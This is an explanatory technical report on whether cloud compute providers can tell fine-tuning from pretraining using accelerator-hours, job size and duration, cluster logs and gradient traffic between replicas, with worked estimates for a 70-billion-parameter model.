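# Telling Fine-Tuning from Pretraining by Job Size, Duration and Gradient Traffic

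## What separates pretraining, continued pretraining and fine-tuning, and what can a provider see?

Developers build large language models in stages. They first pretrain a model from scratch on a very large and varied body of text. In later stages, usually called fine-tuning, they train it further to do a narrower job well. This training runs on accelerators, chips such as GPUs and TPUs that suit the arithmetic of AI models, and many developers rent them from a cloud company, or compute provider. The provider can count the accelerators a customer uses, time the job and often measure the data that moves between machines, but it does not normally look at the customer's code, data or model. How well these measurements can distinguish fine-tuning from pretraining matters to regulators because laws such as the EU's AI Act sort models partly by the number of arithmetic operations used to train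 them.

### The training step

A model consists mostly of weights, which are numbers arranged in large matrices. Text enters as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The accelerators run the tokens through a series of matrix multiplications to produce a probability for every possible next token. Training is a loop that adjusts the weights until those probabilities fit the training text, and each pass through the loop is a training step.

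A training step begins with the forward pass, in which the model processes a batch of text and the software computes the loss, a score for how badly the model predicted each next token. The backward pass then goes through the layers in reverse and computes a gradient for each weight, meaning how much the loss would rise or fall if that weight moved slightly. Finally, the optimizer uses the gradients to shift each weight a little in the direction that lowers the loss. A large job runs several copies of the model, called replicas, side by side on different shares of the batch. The accelerators have to combine the replicas' gradients before the update, and this exchange is the gradient traffic.

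The training step also determines how much compute a run uses. For a typical layer, the forward pass needs one matrix multiplication and the backward pass needs two, according to *LLM-PowerTrace* (Wang, Singh and colleagues, 2026). In the forward pass, each weight is used in one multiplication and one addition per token, which makes 2 FLOP (floating-point operations, the unit of training compute). The backward pass takes about twice as many. A run in which every weight may change therefore uses roughly 6 FLOP per weight per token. As an example of step size, Liu, Neubig and Xiong (2025), in *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions*, pretrained models of up to a billion weights on 128 billion tokens in about 61,000 steps, or about 2.1 million tokens per step.

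Fine-tuning repeats this loop of forward pass, backward pass and update, but fine-tuning methods differ in which weights they update. Wang and colleagues describe the same sequence in their dataset, which records the power draw of 1,788 fine-tuning runs, and they use those runs to represent training in general. This is an assumption for large pretraining jobs, because the runs in their main collection used four GPUs each.

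### Five kinds of training

Pretraining starts from random weights and trains the model to predict each token from the tokens before it. Developers can use almost any text without labelling it, because the next token in the text is always the correct answer. The result is a base model, which continues text competently but is not specialized for a particular task.

Continued pretraining trains a base model further with the same next-token objective on a large new dataset, such as legal text, another language or code. For example, Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes how the company, which makes a code editor, further trained Kimi K2.5, an existing model with 1.04 trillion parameters, on a large dataset that was mostly code. This kind of training can erode the model's earlier abilities. The survey *Continual Learning in Transition* (2026) describes a remedy that Ibrahim and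 colleagues tried on models of up to 10 billion parameters. They raised the learning rate (the size of each update) again at the start and mixed a little of the old data into the new, neither of which changes the arithmetic of a training step.

Full fine-tuning also starts from a base model and can change every weight, but it usually uses a small dataset, often pairs of instructions and good responses. *LoRA* (Hu, Shen and colleagues, 2021) writes the result as Φ₀ + ΔΦ, where Φ₀ is the original weights and ΔΦ is the change. ΔΦ contains as many numbers as the model, 175 billion for OpenAI's GPT-3.

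Such runs tend to be short because their datasets are small. In *The Finetuner's Fallacy* (2026), a team at the data company DatologyAI fine-tuned one-billion-parameter models on specialist datasets of about 300 million tokens. The loss on held-out text began to rise after roughly five passes through the data, or about 1.5 billion tokens. The team had pretrained the same models on 200 billion tokens.

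LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation, freezes the base weights and trains small matrices beside them. Take a weight matrix W with input width d_in and output width d_out. During LoRA training the layer computes with

W + BA

in place of W, where B has d_out rows and r columns, and A has r rows and d_in columns. (Implementations also multiply BA by a constant.) The number r, the rank, is far smaller than either width. Hu and colleagues set B to zero at the start, so that training begins from exactly the base model. Full fine-tuning of this one matrix would change d_in × d_out weights. LoRA, as *Bayesian-LoRA* (2026) gives the count, trains r × (d_in + d_out).

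Each of GPT-3's attention matrices is 12,288 by 12,288, so full fine-tuning updates about 151 million weights per matrix, while LoRA at rank 4 trains 98,304 parameters. Hu and colleagues adapted two of these matrices per layer and froze everything else. Across GPT-3's 96 layers, that leaves about 19 million trainable parameters out of 175 billion, which accounts for the roughly 10,000-fold reduction they report. Replicas therefore exchange far fewer gradients. The computation shrinks much less, because the forward and backward passes still go through the frozen weights. Hu and colleagues measured 43.1 tokens per second per GPU with LoRA and 32.5 with full fine-tuning.

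Reinforcement-learning post-training trains a model on its own output. In Cursor's version, the system picks a coding task, has the model produce a group of attempts, scores them, and updates all the model's weights to make high-scoring attempts more likely. The training machines still run forward passes, backward passes and weight updates, but at the same time a separate set of machines generates the attempts and needs fresh copies of the weights as training proceeds.

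| Kind of training | Starting weights | Data | Weights that may change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | Random | Very large, general | All |
| Continued pretraining | Base model | Large, new, same next-token objective | Normally all |
| Full fine-tuning | Base model | Usually small | All |
| LoRA | Base model, frozen | Usually small | Only the added matrices A and B |
| Reinforcement-learning post-training | Base model or a fine-tuned one | The model's own scored attempts | All, or only LoRA matrices |

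LoRA determines which weights change during training, but not the task the model is trained for. The machine-learning writer Sebastian Raschka explains in an article on the training stages that a developer can train on the same dataset either by updating all the weights or by using LoRA.

### Where authors draw the border

Continued pretraining has the same objective as pretraining but starts from a trained model, as fine-tuning does, and authors disagree about how to classify it. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024), a study of compute providers as intermediaries for AI regulation, divides a model's life into design, training, enhancement and deployment. Enhancement means refining a trained model on a smaller dataset, and includes both fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Cursor's run fits this scheme awkwardly because it started from a trained model but used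 a large dataset.

Liu and colleagues use "midtraining" for a phase between pretraining and the final fine-tuning that mixes specialist data with general data. In their ordering, pretraining uses the most data, midtraining less and fine-tuning the least. They treat continued pretraining as the limiting case of midtraining, with no general data. They acknowledge that the word has no standard definition, as does *OctoThinker* (2025), which also places midtraining between the other two phases in compute and data. *Continual Learning in Transition* instead describes continued pretraining by the form of its data, as adaptation to a stream of text without task labels.

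Raschka draws the formal boundary by whether the process creates a broad base model or adapts an existing one, not by size. He notes that a long continued-pretraining run can use more data than a small model's original training did. The overlap is even wider in compute. Kimi K2.5 activates only 32 billion of its weights per token, so by the rule of 6 FLOP per weight per token, training it further on a little over 6 billion tokens takes as much compute as pretraining DatologyAI's one-billion-parameter model on 200 billion tokens.

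Labels don't help much either. The last phase of what Cursor calls continued pretraining is a short round of supervised fine-tuning on selected coding tasks. The DatologyAI team mixes the fine-tuning dataset into pretraining from the first step, at up to 5% of the tokens, and then fine-tunes on it again.

Raschka's distinction relies on the purpose of the training, which someone outside the job can't see. The starting weights are a sharper criterion because they are either random or not. But a developer who resumes a paused pretraining run from a checkpoint, a saved copy of the weights, also starts the second session from an existing model.

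### What a provider can see

Heim and colleagues list what compute providers collect, drawing on privacy policies and conversations with large and small providers. In their list, a node is a single computer, usually with several accelerators, and a cluster is a group of linked nodes.

| Type of data | Examples | Did providers collect it in 2024? | Can the customer disguise it? |
|---|---|---|---|
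| Customer records | Name, billing address, IP addresses, times of access | Yes | Much of it |
| Billing records | Hardware requested, hours of use | Yes | Hardly or not at all |
| Cluster-level measurements | Power consumption, network traffic between nodes | Yes | Partly, probably at a cost in speed |
| Node-level measurements | Activity of accelerator cores, use of memory bandwidth | Some did | Partly, probably at a cost in speed |
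| Workload contents | Code, data, training settings | No; providers cannot typically inspect or keep it | Already hidden |

The last column holds the judgement of Heim and colleagues, who did not run experiments on evasion.

They see two main uses for the middle rows. Workload classification means deciding from outside what kind of job a customer is running. Compute accounting means estimating how many operations the customer's jobs used, whatever the jobs were. Billing records alone give an upper limit. For example, a customer who rents 1,000 accelerators for 30 days, each with a peak speed of 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, can use at most about 2.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP. If the chips ran at 34% of peak, a rate that Heim and colleagues assume in one of their examples, the total is nearer 9 × 10²³ FLOP. Without some classification, compute accounting cannot show whether that total went into one training run,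 twenty small ones, or answering users' questions with a finished model.

Two years later, this still holds, and node-level data has become easier to get. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, rates monitoring through providers' metadata and billing records as "currently deployable", the highest grade on a four-point scale. Ansari stresses that coverage is limited, because each provider sees only its own machines and no provider's records cover a developer's privately owned hardware. Ansari's assessment relies on Heim and colleagues' work, so it is weak as independent confirmation.

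Providers' technical documentation is better evidence. CoreWeave, a GPU cloud company, installs NVIDIA's monitoring tool on every server in its managed service, and in *More visibility, fewer issues* it promises customers the same view of the hardware that it has. *CMK Telemetry*, from Crusoe, another GPU cloud company, lists average operations per second across a group of machines, which the software calculates by multiplying the measured activity of the chips' matrix units by their theoretical peak. Heim and colleagues had proposed much the same calculation for compute accounting, and at Crusoe it is a standard dashboard figure. NVIDIA offers a fleet-monitoring service whose agent gathers regular measurements from every enrolled machine.

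Such readings come from software on the machine, which a customer who controls the machine may be able to manipulate. Power draw is harder to fake. In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) separated training from other work with 97% accuracy using only a probe on a single GPU's power supply.

The bottom row of the table also remains accurate. On Nitro machines from AWS, Amazon's cloud business, no employee can log in to the host or read a customer's memory, and maintenance staff can run only a limited set of logged and audited commands. AWS would presumably find it harder than CoreWeave to impose node-level measurement that depends on software inside the customer's machine. Heim and colleagues suggest confidential computing as a possible way around this barrier, though they note that nobody had yet fully validated it in production.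 It would use protected areas of a chip to let customers prove a chosen fact about a job, such as which dataset it used, without revealing anything else.

*Beyond Pre-Training* (Conciatore, Schuppli and colleagues, 2026), from the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre, states that fine-tuning and inference (running a finished model) use hardware in significantly different patterns from pretraining. But it groups fine-tuning with inference, which has no backward pass, so this doesn't establish how a fine-tuning job alone would look.

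To tell the kinds of training apart, a provider has to determine how large the run is and whether it started from an existing model. Billing records and hardware measurements give direct evidence of size. No entry in the first four rows of the table records the starting weights, so the provider has to infer the starting point from indirect signs or ask the customer.

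## How many accelerators do these jobs use, and for how long?

Billing records tell a provider how many accelerators a customer rented for a job and for how many hours. The product of the two, accelerator-hours, is the most direct measure of a job's size that the provider has. Two formulas connect it to the model and the dataset, which the provider can't see:

compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

run time ≈ compute ÷ (accelerators × useful speed)

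The 6 is the number of FLOP per weight per token in a training step that updates every weight. *Welfare, Improvability, and Variance* (2026), a paper on benchmark design that also estimates the cost of training runs, uses the same rule. Useful speed, the FLOP per second that an accelerator contributes to training, is well below the advertised peak because chips spend time waiting for data and for each other. Wang and colleagues list a peak of 989 trillion FLOP per second for NVIDIA's H100 in the 16-bit number format common in training, and *Welfare, Improvability, and Variance* takes 40% of peak as typical. That makes about 4 × 10¹⁴ useful FLOP per second.

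### A worked example

Pretraining a model with 70 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens takes 6 × (70 × 10⁹) × (15 × 10¹²) = 6.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP if the model uses every parameter to process every token. One accelerator running at 4 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second would need about 4.4 million hours, so 16,384 accelerators would need 11 days. The table gives the same calculation for three other kinds of training on this model.

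| Job on a 70-billion-parameter model | Tokens | Compute (FLOP) | Accelerator-hours | Accelerators | Run time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | 15 trillion | 6.3 × 10²⁴ | 4.4 million | 16,384 | 11 days |
| Continued pretraining | 1 trillion | 4.2 × 10²³ | 290,000 | 1,024 | 12 days |
| Full fine-tuning | 1 billion | 4.2 × 10²⁰ | 290 | 16 | 18 hours |
| LoRA | 50 million | 1.4 × 10¹⁹ | 10 | 4 | Under 3 hours |

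The LoRA row uses 4 FLOP per parameter per token, because LoRA skips part of the backward pass.

Duration alone does not distinguish pretraining from continued pretraining here, since one takes 11 days and the other 12. It is a poor guide in general because the customer chooses how many accelerators to use. On 16,384 accelerators, the continued pretraining job would finish in about 18 hours, about as long as full fine-tuning takes on 16.

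Accelerator-hours are harder to shift in this way. In the table, pretraining uses 15 times as many as continued pretraining, which uses 1,000 times as many as full fine-tuning. But accelerator-hours indicate only the product of parameters and tokens, so the 290,000 used for continued pretraining could also pretrain a 4.7-billion-parameter model from random weights on 15 trillion tokens.

### How far the rule can be trusted

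The rule has to count only the weights active for each token, because mixture-of-experts models send each token through a few of many parallel sub-networks. Upstage's *Solar Open Technical Report* (2026) describes a Korean model with 102 billion parameters, 12 billion of them active per token. Upstage pretrained it on 19.7 trillion tokens, which comes to 1.4 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Counting all the parameters would give more than eight times as much. Upstage's *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a successor with 250 billion parameters, 15 billion of them active, trained on about 12 trillion tokens. It is two and a half times as large, but its pretraining took about a quarter less compute.

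Long texts push the figure the other way, because the 6 in the rule leaves out multiplications that involve no weights. These occur in attention, the part of the model that relates each token to the others in the same text. For a 70-billion-parameter model with 80 layers and a width of 8,192, Wang and colleagues' formulas give an estimate of about 2% extra compute when each text is 1,024 tokens long and about 60% at 32,768 tokens. Upstage used texts of 32,000 and then 100,000 tokens in the last phases of Solar Open's pretraining, but only after training on most of the tokens at a length of 4,000.

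The assumed speed is the other weak point, but we can check it against documented runs. *Olmo 3* (2025), the Allen Institute for AI's report on its open model family, describes pretraining a 32-billion-parameter model on 5.5 trillion tokens, using 512 H100s for 9.5 days and then 1,024 for 35 days. That is 1.06 × 10²⁴ FLOP in about 977,000 GPU-hours, or 3.0 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second per GPU, including stoppages. Solar Open's engineers reached 7,200 tokens per second on each of their newer B200 GPUs, or 5.2 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second.

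*SAKURAONE* (Konishi, Tsubouchi and Tsuruta, 2026), which describes an 800-GPU cluster in Japan, reports the highest speeds. In a benchmark based on pretraining a model the size of GPT-3 (175 billion parameters), the cluster's H100s each sustained between 7.1 × 10¹⁴ and 8.2 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second. The paper compares this with a peak of 1.979 × 10¹⁵, which is the H100's figure for 8-bit numbers and twice its 16-bit figure. So a provider that assumes 4 × 10¹⁴ for every H100 or B200 will be wrong by up to about a factor of two, which is small compared with the thousandfold gap between continued pretraining and full fine-tuning in the example.

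### Why LoRA needs fewer accelerators

Memory sets the smallest number of accelerators a job can run on. When a job trains all the weights, the accelerators have to hold the weights, their gradients and the optimizer's working data. *Characterization of Large Language Model Development in the Datacenter* (2024), a study of the Acme datacenter at Shanghai AI Laboratory, puts these at 2, 2 and 12 bytes per parameter for Adam, the usual optimizer. The 12 bytes are a more precise copy of the weight and two running averages computed from its gradients, at 4 bytes each.

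At 16 bytes per parameter, a 70-billion-parameter model needs 1,120 gigabytes of memory. An H100 has 80 gigabytes, so this data would completely fill 14 of them. Training also has to store activations, the intermediate results of the forward pass that the backward pass reuses. Cloud servers usually contain eight GPUs, so 16 is the smallest convenient number.

LoRA's frozen base weights have no gradients or optimizer data, so they take 2 bytes each, or 140 gigabytes for a 70-billion-parameter model. Conciatore and colleagues give the same figure for a checkpoint of that size. The small added matrices need 16 bytes per parameter, but 100 million added parameters take only 1.6 gigabytes. The total is about an eighth of what full fine-tuning needs. Two H100s could barely hold it, while four leave room for the activations. In the smallest of the LoRA benchmark runs that Konishi and colleagues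 report, on Llama 2 70B, each replica occupied four GPUs.

QLoRA, a variant of LoRA, shrinks the frozen weights further by storing each in 4 bits. This brings the 70-billion-parameter model down to 35 gigabytes, which fits on one H100. However, Wang and colleagues found that QLoRA was slower and used more energy than either ordinary LoRA or full fine-tuning.

LoRA reduces the arithmetic much less, by about a third. For each weight matrix, ordinary training needs one multiplication in the forward pass and two in the backward pass. One of the backward multiplications passes the gradient to the preceding layer, and the other computes the gradient of the matrix's own weights. LoRA still has to pass the gradient back, because its added matrices sit in many layers, but it can skip computing the gradient of the frozen weights, which leaves two of the three multiplications.

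The saving is smaller for long texts, since LoRA doesn't reduce the weight-free multiplications inside attention. Wang and colleagues' formulas give a saving of 33% at 1,024 tokens and about 21% at 32,768 for the 70-billion-parameter model above. Cutting a third of the arithmetic should raise speed by 50%, but Hu and colleagues measured a gain of about 33% on GPT-3.

Memory sets the minimum number of accelerators, and the amount of computation determines how many more are worth renting. The pretraining job in the example would fit on the same 16 accelerators as full fine-tuning, but it would take 31 years to run. The LoRA job needs only 10 accelerator-hours, so its owner gains little from using more than four accelerators.

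A provider can estimate the largest model that a customer can fully train by dividing the total memory of the rented accelerators by 16 bytes per parameter. For four H100s the limit is 20 billion parameters, and activations lower it further. A job on four H100s therefore can't be full fine-tuning of a 70-billion-parameter model unless the software moves some of the data to the server's ordinary memory, which the Acme team avoided because it slows training. The job could still be LoRA on the large model, full fine-tuning of a 7-billion-parameter model, or pretraining of a smaller one. With thousands of accelerators, the limit is too high to exclude anything.

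A mixture-of-experts model needs memory for all its parameters but computes with only the active ones. Solar Open 2 needs about 4,000 gigabytes of training data in memory, yet it takes no more arithmetic per token than an ordinary model with 15 billion parameters.

### Documented runs

Few developers publish the number of accelerators, days and tokens for a job, but several reports from 2025 and 2026 give enough information to work out all three. At the small end, *LinMix* (2026), a study of how to mix training data, lists the compute used to pretrain models with 1 billion and 4 billion parameters from random weights.

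For supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model on prompts paired with good responses, *Olmo Hybrid* (2026) reports token and GPU counts for a 7-billion-parameter model. *Safety Mid-Training* (2026) reports how long one run took on a 4-billion-parameter model.

| Kind | Run | Tokens | Accelerators | Time | Accelerator-hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | *Olmo 3*, 32B | 5.5 trillion | 512 H100, then 1,024 | 9.5 days, then 35 | 977,000 |
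| Pretraining | Upstage, Solar Open, 102B (12B active) | 19.7 trillion | 480 B200 | 66 days (calculated) | 760,000 |
| Pretraining | *LinMix*, 4B | 80 billion | 32 GH200 | 2.2 days | 1,700 |
| Pretraining | *LinMix*, 1B | 32 billion | 16 GH200 | 15 hours | 233 |
| Continued pretraining | Upstage, Solar Open midtraining | 1.15 trillion | 480 B200 | 4 days (calculated) | 44,000 |
| Continued pretraining | *Olmo 3*, 32B midtraining | 100 billion in each of two runs | 512 H100 per run | 1.5 days, with merging and evaluation | At most 37,000 |
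| Supervised fine-tuning | *Olmo Hybrid*, 7B, reasoning data | 47.6 billion | 64 | 22 hours (calculated) | 1,400 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | *Olmo Hybrid*, 7B, instruction data | 3.4 billion | 64 | 1.5 hours (calculated) | 100 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | *Safety Mid-Training*, 4B | Three passes over 9,000 examples | 4 RTX Pro 6000 | 1.5 hours | 6 |
| LoRA | Konishi and colleagues, 70B benchmark | – | 8 H100 | 28 minutes | 4 |
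| LoRA | Konishi and colleagues, 70B benchmark | – | 768 H100 | 76 seconds | 16 |

The calculated times for Solar Open assume that training ran at its final speed throughout. The engineers reached that speed only after a series of improvements, so the real pretraining run probably took longer. Upstage had planned for three months. The times for Olmo Hybrid assume 4 × 10¹⁴ useful FLOP per second and token totals that already include both passes through the data.

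In these reports, pretraining at full scale takes hundreds of thousands of accelerator-hours or more, continued pretraining takes tens of thousands, and supervised fine-tuning takes from a handful to a little over a thousand. Small pretraining runs are exceptions. *LinMix* used 16 accelerators for 15 hours to pretrain a 1-billion-parameter model, while the fine-tuning job in the worked example uses 16 for 18 hours. The 4-billion-parameter pretraining run took about as many accelerator-hours as Olmo Hybrid's larger fine-tuning run. *LinMix* also pretrained thousands of 30-million-parameter models, each taking 12 minutes on one GPU. A small job could therefore be any kind of training, but a job of several hundred thousand accelerator-hours is very unlikely to be LoRA or an ordinary supervised fine-tuning run.

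The number of accelerators distinguishes these kinds of job less well than accelerator-hours do. Upstage ran Solar Open's midtraining on the same infrastructure as pretraining, so cluster size would not reveal the change. In the LoRA benchmark, going from 8 GPUs to 768 cut the time from 28 minutes to 76 seconds but used about four times the GPU-hours. Few customers would pay for that, but a rule that treats any job on hundreds of GPUs as pretraining would misclassify it.

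Fine-tuning is also harder to tell from pretraining when both run on a reserved cluster. The Allen Institute reserved 1,024 H100s for Olmo 3 for about 56 days, which would cost $2.75 million at $2 per GPU-hour. Pretraining, midtraining and the extension to longer texts took about 47 days. The other nine went to supervised fine-tuning, preference tuning and reinforcement learning, with each stage run several times to compare settings. A bill for the whole reservation would show a single block of 1,024 GPUs, so the provider would need logs of individual jobs or measurements from the machines to find the boundaries between stages.

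Pretraining's reported share is higher for older runs. In its December 2024 report on DeepSeek-V3, the Chinese developer DeepSeek counted 2.664 million GPU-hours for pretraining on 2,048 H800 chips. The training that came after both pretraining and the extension to longer texts took only 5,000. Olmo 3's nine days out of 56 appear to be a much larger share for this later training, but the figures aren't directly comparable because DeepSeek counted only its final training run, while the Olmo 3 figure includes repeated runs and a day lost to instability.

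### What cluster logs show

Published runs are a biased sample because developers tend to write about the models they finish. Logs from whole clusters also include tests, failures and abandoned attempts. The Acme study covers logs from March to August 2023 from two clusters, Seren and Kalos, which have 4,704 A100 GPUs in total. The team sorted jobs into types by the division that ran them and by job names and similar records.

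Pretraining made up 0.9% of jobs in Seren but used 69.5% of the GPU time; in Kalos, it made up 3.2% of jobs and used 94.0%. Evaluations, which test a model's abilities, made up 92.9% of jobs in Kalos but used 0.8% of the GPU time. Pretraining jobs often requested more than 100 GPUs, while evaluations typically needed fewer than four. Jobs on 256 or more GPUs took over 96% of the GPU time in Kalos, so a provider could have found nearly all the pretraining there by size alone.

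The same rule fails on SAKURAONE, the cluster that Konishi and colleagues describe. One project had the whole cluster, and between December 2024 and March 2025 it continued pretraining two existing models, Llama 3.1 (70 billion parameters) and Qwen2.5 (72 billion), on Japanese medical data. Instruction tuning followed. Jobs on 17 or more servers (at least 136 GPUs) made up 3.3% of all jobs and used 73.3% of the GPU time. A small share of jobs also used most of the GPU time in Acme, but on SAKURAONE the large jobs were mostly continued pretraining. Classifying them by size would wrongly suggest that the project pretrained models from scratch.

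The SAKURAONE log also shows job sizes changing during a project. From mid-January to early March, users regularly submitted jobs on 17 to 32 servers. From mid-February, jobs on 3 to 16 servers became more common, which Konishi and colleagues read as the move to fine-tuning. The typical job on 17 to 32 servers kept its GPUs busy 98.4% of the time, compared with 42.0% to 92.2% for jobs on 3 to 16 servers, depending on the exact size. If other clusters behave the same way, rented hours overstate compute more for fine-tuning jobs than for large training runs.

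Neither of the newer logs, from SAKURAONE and Solar Open's cluster, has a separate label for fine-tuning jobs. Konishi and colleagues infer the type of each SAKURAONE job from its size and date, so their data can't be used to test whether size reveals the type. The Solar Open log covers the pretraining of one model. Acme has a label for supervised fine-tuning, but only in Seren, and the data dates from 2023. Its labels also depend on the laboratory's own job names and divisions, which a cloud customer could choose freely or withhold. Wang and colleagues' power traces have reliable labels, but they come from controlled experiments, so they don't show how often real customers run each kind of job or at what size.

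### How failures split long runs

A pretraining run that lasts weeks rarely appears in the logs as one long job. In both Acme clusters, under 5% of jobs lasted more than a day, and the median pretraining job was less than ten times as long as the median job of other types. The Acme team attributes this to frequent failures during pretraining. That explanation makes sense only if the 5% refers to pretraining jobs. Pretraining was 3.2% of all jobs in Kalos, so under 5% of all jobs there could have lasted more than a day even if no pretraining job had failed.

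The accelerators in a training run work in step, so one failed GPU or network link can stop the whole job. The developers then restart it from the last checkpoint, and the scheduler records a new job. Such failures are frequent, especially in larger jobs, which have more parts that can fail. Lablup's *From Detection to Recovery* (2026), which analyzes the cluster where Upstage trained Solar Open, cites two examples. Meta had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, or about one every three hours, while pretraining its 405-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model (2024) on up to 16,384 GPUs. Another team estimates that a cluster of 100,000 GPUs would have a failure roughly every 30 minutes.

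Solar Open's training run, on 480 GPUs, broke down about every 56 hours. Over 73 days, Lablup, whose software managed the cluster, counted 224 training sessions that each used several servers, the longest lasting 9.3 days. Full-size sessions occupied the cluster about 96.6% of the time, so if all 224 were full-size, the average one lasted under eight hours. Many were probably very short, because restarts often failed. Lablup found 12 chains of automatic restarts, with 73 attempts in total, and only a third of the chains got the run going again.

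A provider can often link the sessions of a single job. These sessions came from the same customer and ran on nearly the same machines, since the cluster had only three spare servers beyond the 60 a full-size session used. Automatic restarts typically came 11 minutes after the previous attempt. Grouping sessions by customer, machines and short gaps would show 480 GPUs busy for most of 73 days. Some gaps are long, though. After network errors in Acme, the median wait was about seven minutes but the average was nearly ten hours. Each restarted session also begins from saved weights, as a fine-tuning job does.

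Failures add little to the total compute. In Solar Open's run, an abnormal stop lost about one hour of training on average, and reloading the checkpoint and data took another 33 minutes. With 56 hours between stops, this added less than 3% to the accelerator-hours.

Even a single fragment can be large. The most common serious hardware fault in Acme was an error in NVLink, the connection between GPUs in the same server. The 54 jobs it stopped had used an average of 800 GPUs for 14 hours, though half had run for less than three hours. On average, each had used nearly 9,800 GPU-hours. Going by peak speeds, an A100 does about a third of the work of an H100, so this is roughly 3,100 H100-hours, about ten times the total for the full fine-tuning job in the worked example.

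## How much gradient traffic does each kind of job produce?

Accelerator-hours measure how much work a job does, but not how many weights it changes. Traffic between accelerators is a better indicator of that number, because the replicas in a training job must combine a gradient for every trainable weight before each update. Providers already measure network traffic between servers, and can do so without running software inside the customer's machines.

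### How replicas combine their gradients

After the backward pass, each replica holds gradients computed from its own share of the batch. The replicas must average these gradients so that every copy of the model makes the same update. If each of eight replicas sent its gradients to all the others, it would send seven full copies. Training software avoids this with an operation called all-reduce, often arranged as a ring where each replica sends data only to the next one.

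*The Life of a Token* (Avesani, Gu and colleagues, 2026), a tutorial on the network traffic of language-model training, divides ring all-reduce into two phases. With four replicas, each replica splits its gradients into four chunks. In the first phase, each replica passes a chunk to its neighbour, which adds its own values and passes on the sum. After three rounds, each replica holds one chunk with the total from all four. In the second phase, the replicas pass these finished chunks round the ring for three more rounds, until every replica has all of them. Each replica has then sent six chunks, or 1.5 times the size of its gradients.

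With n replicas, each phase takes n − 1 rounds, and in each round a replica sends 1/n of its gradients. This gives the general formula:

data sent per replica per step = 2(n − 1)/n × trainable parameters × bytes per gradient

Replicas usually send gradients as 16-bit numbers, which take 2 bytes each. The factor 2(n − 1)/n, where n is the number of replicas, is 1 for two replicas and 1.75 for eight, and it never reaches 2.

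The choice of all-reduce algorithm hardly affects total traffic. According to the survey *Communication optimization strategies for distributed deep neural network training* (2020), Patarasuk and colleagues proved in 2009 that no all-reduce algorithm can use bandwidth more efficiently than a ring. Avesani and colleagues show that a tree-shaped all-reduce moves the same total as a ring in fewer rounds, which suits small messages.

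A large replica is split across several accelerators, each holding a slice of the model. Each accelerator exchanges gradients only with those holding the same slice in other replicas, so its gradient traffic is the figure above divided by the number of accelerators per replica. Li, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Analyzing Communication Predictability in LLM Training*, calculated traffic in this way from the model's architecture and its layout across the hardware, without running the job. Their results closely matched measured traffic for models with 39 to 145 billion parameters.

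The formula does not depend on the dataset, the training objective or the starting weights. Pretraining, continued pretraining and full fine-tuning of the same model on the same layout therefore produce the same gradient traffic per step, but they run for different numbers of steps.

### Full training and LoRA on a 70-billion-parameter model

Suppose a customer trains every weight of a 70-billion-parameter model on 128 accelerators, arranged as eight replicas of 16. Each accelerator holds about 4.4 billion weights, whose gradients take 8.75 gigabytes. Each accelerator sends 1.75 times that amount, or 15.3 gigabytes, per step.

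If each step covers 2 million tokens, a fine-tuning run on 1 billion tokens needs 500 steps, and pretraining on 15 trillion tokens needs 7.5 million steps. Pretraining would normally use many more accelerators, but this adds little to the traffic each one sends per step. With 16,384 accelerators, or 1,024 replicas, each accelerator would send 17.5 gigabytes per step, 14% more than with eight replicas.

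Suppose the customer uses LoRA at rank 16 on the four attention matrices in each layer. In Llama 2 70B, which has 80 layers, two of these matrices are 8,192 by 8,192 and two are 8,192 by 1,024. LoRA trains 819,200 parameters per layer, or 65.5 million in total. Each of the same 128 accelerators sends about 14 megabytes per step, roughly a thousandth of the traffic from full training. Sending the gradients as 32-bit numbers would double that to 29 megabytes, and raising the rank to 256 would multiply either figure by 16.

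The saving is smaller for smaller models, because the added matrices make up a larger share of the weights. *FCDP* (Park, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports that rank-16 LoRA has 13 million trainable parameters on the 6.7-billion-parameter LLaMA-7B, about 500 times fewer than the full model. *FedQuad* (2025) reports a smaller reduction for RoBERTa-large, a much smaller language model, in federated fine-tuning, where separate devices train a shared model and periodically exchange updates. LoRA cut the data each device sent per round from 1,355 megabytes to 6, a factor of about 225.

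These figures cover only gradients exchanged between replicas, so the formula gives zero for a job with one replica (n = 1). Full fine-tuning of a 70-billion-parameter model can run as a single replica on 16 accelerators, the smallest convenient number. It may still produce heavy traffic between those accelerators, because they have to work together on one copy of the model.

### Traffic inside a split replica

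Developers have two common ways to split a model. Pipeline parallelism gives each group of accelerators a different block of successive layers, while tensor parallelism splits the matrices inside each layer. With both methods, accelerators send activations during the forward pass and the matching gradients during the backward pass.

In the 70-billion-parameter example, one server of eight accelerators could hold the first 40 layers of each replica and a second server the other 40. For each token, the first server then sends the second a list of 8,192 numbers, or about 16 kilobytes, and the second returns a list of the same size in the backward pass. Each replica processes 250,000 tokens per step. In Li and colleagues' formulas, each accelerator sends its own copy of these lists to its counterpart in the other server, which adds 4.1 gigabytes per accelerator per step.

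LoRA doesn't reduce this traffic, because the forward and backward passes still go through the frozen layers. Each accelerator therefore sends 19.4 gigabytes per step to other servers with full training and 4.1 gigabytes with LoRA. Full training produces about five times as much total traffic as LoRA, although it produces a thousand times as much gradient traffic.

Tensor parallelism moves far more data. It normally needs four all-reduces of activations per layer, two in the forward pass and two in the backward pass. If each server splits each of its 40 layers across its eight accelerators, each accelerator sends about 1,150 gigabytes per step in these all-reduces. Gradients then make up only about 1.3% of everything it sends, so switching to LoRA would hardly change the total.

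Li and colleagues' measurements are consistent with this. Tensor parallelism accounted for more than 99% of the traffic in all their experiments. Most of the experiments used only two replicas, which keeps gradient traffic low, but adding replicas can at most double it.

Developers normally keep tensor parallelism inside a server because it needs very fast links. On the cluster where Upstage trained Solar Open, according to Lablup, the eight GPUs in each server exchange tensor-parallel data over NVLink. Gradients cross between servers over InfiniBand, a fast network for computing clusters, while storage and management traffic use separate networks. A provider that measures only InfiniBand traffic on such a cluster therefore excludes tensor-parallel traffic and the loading of datasets and checkpoints.

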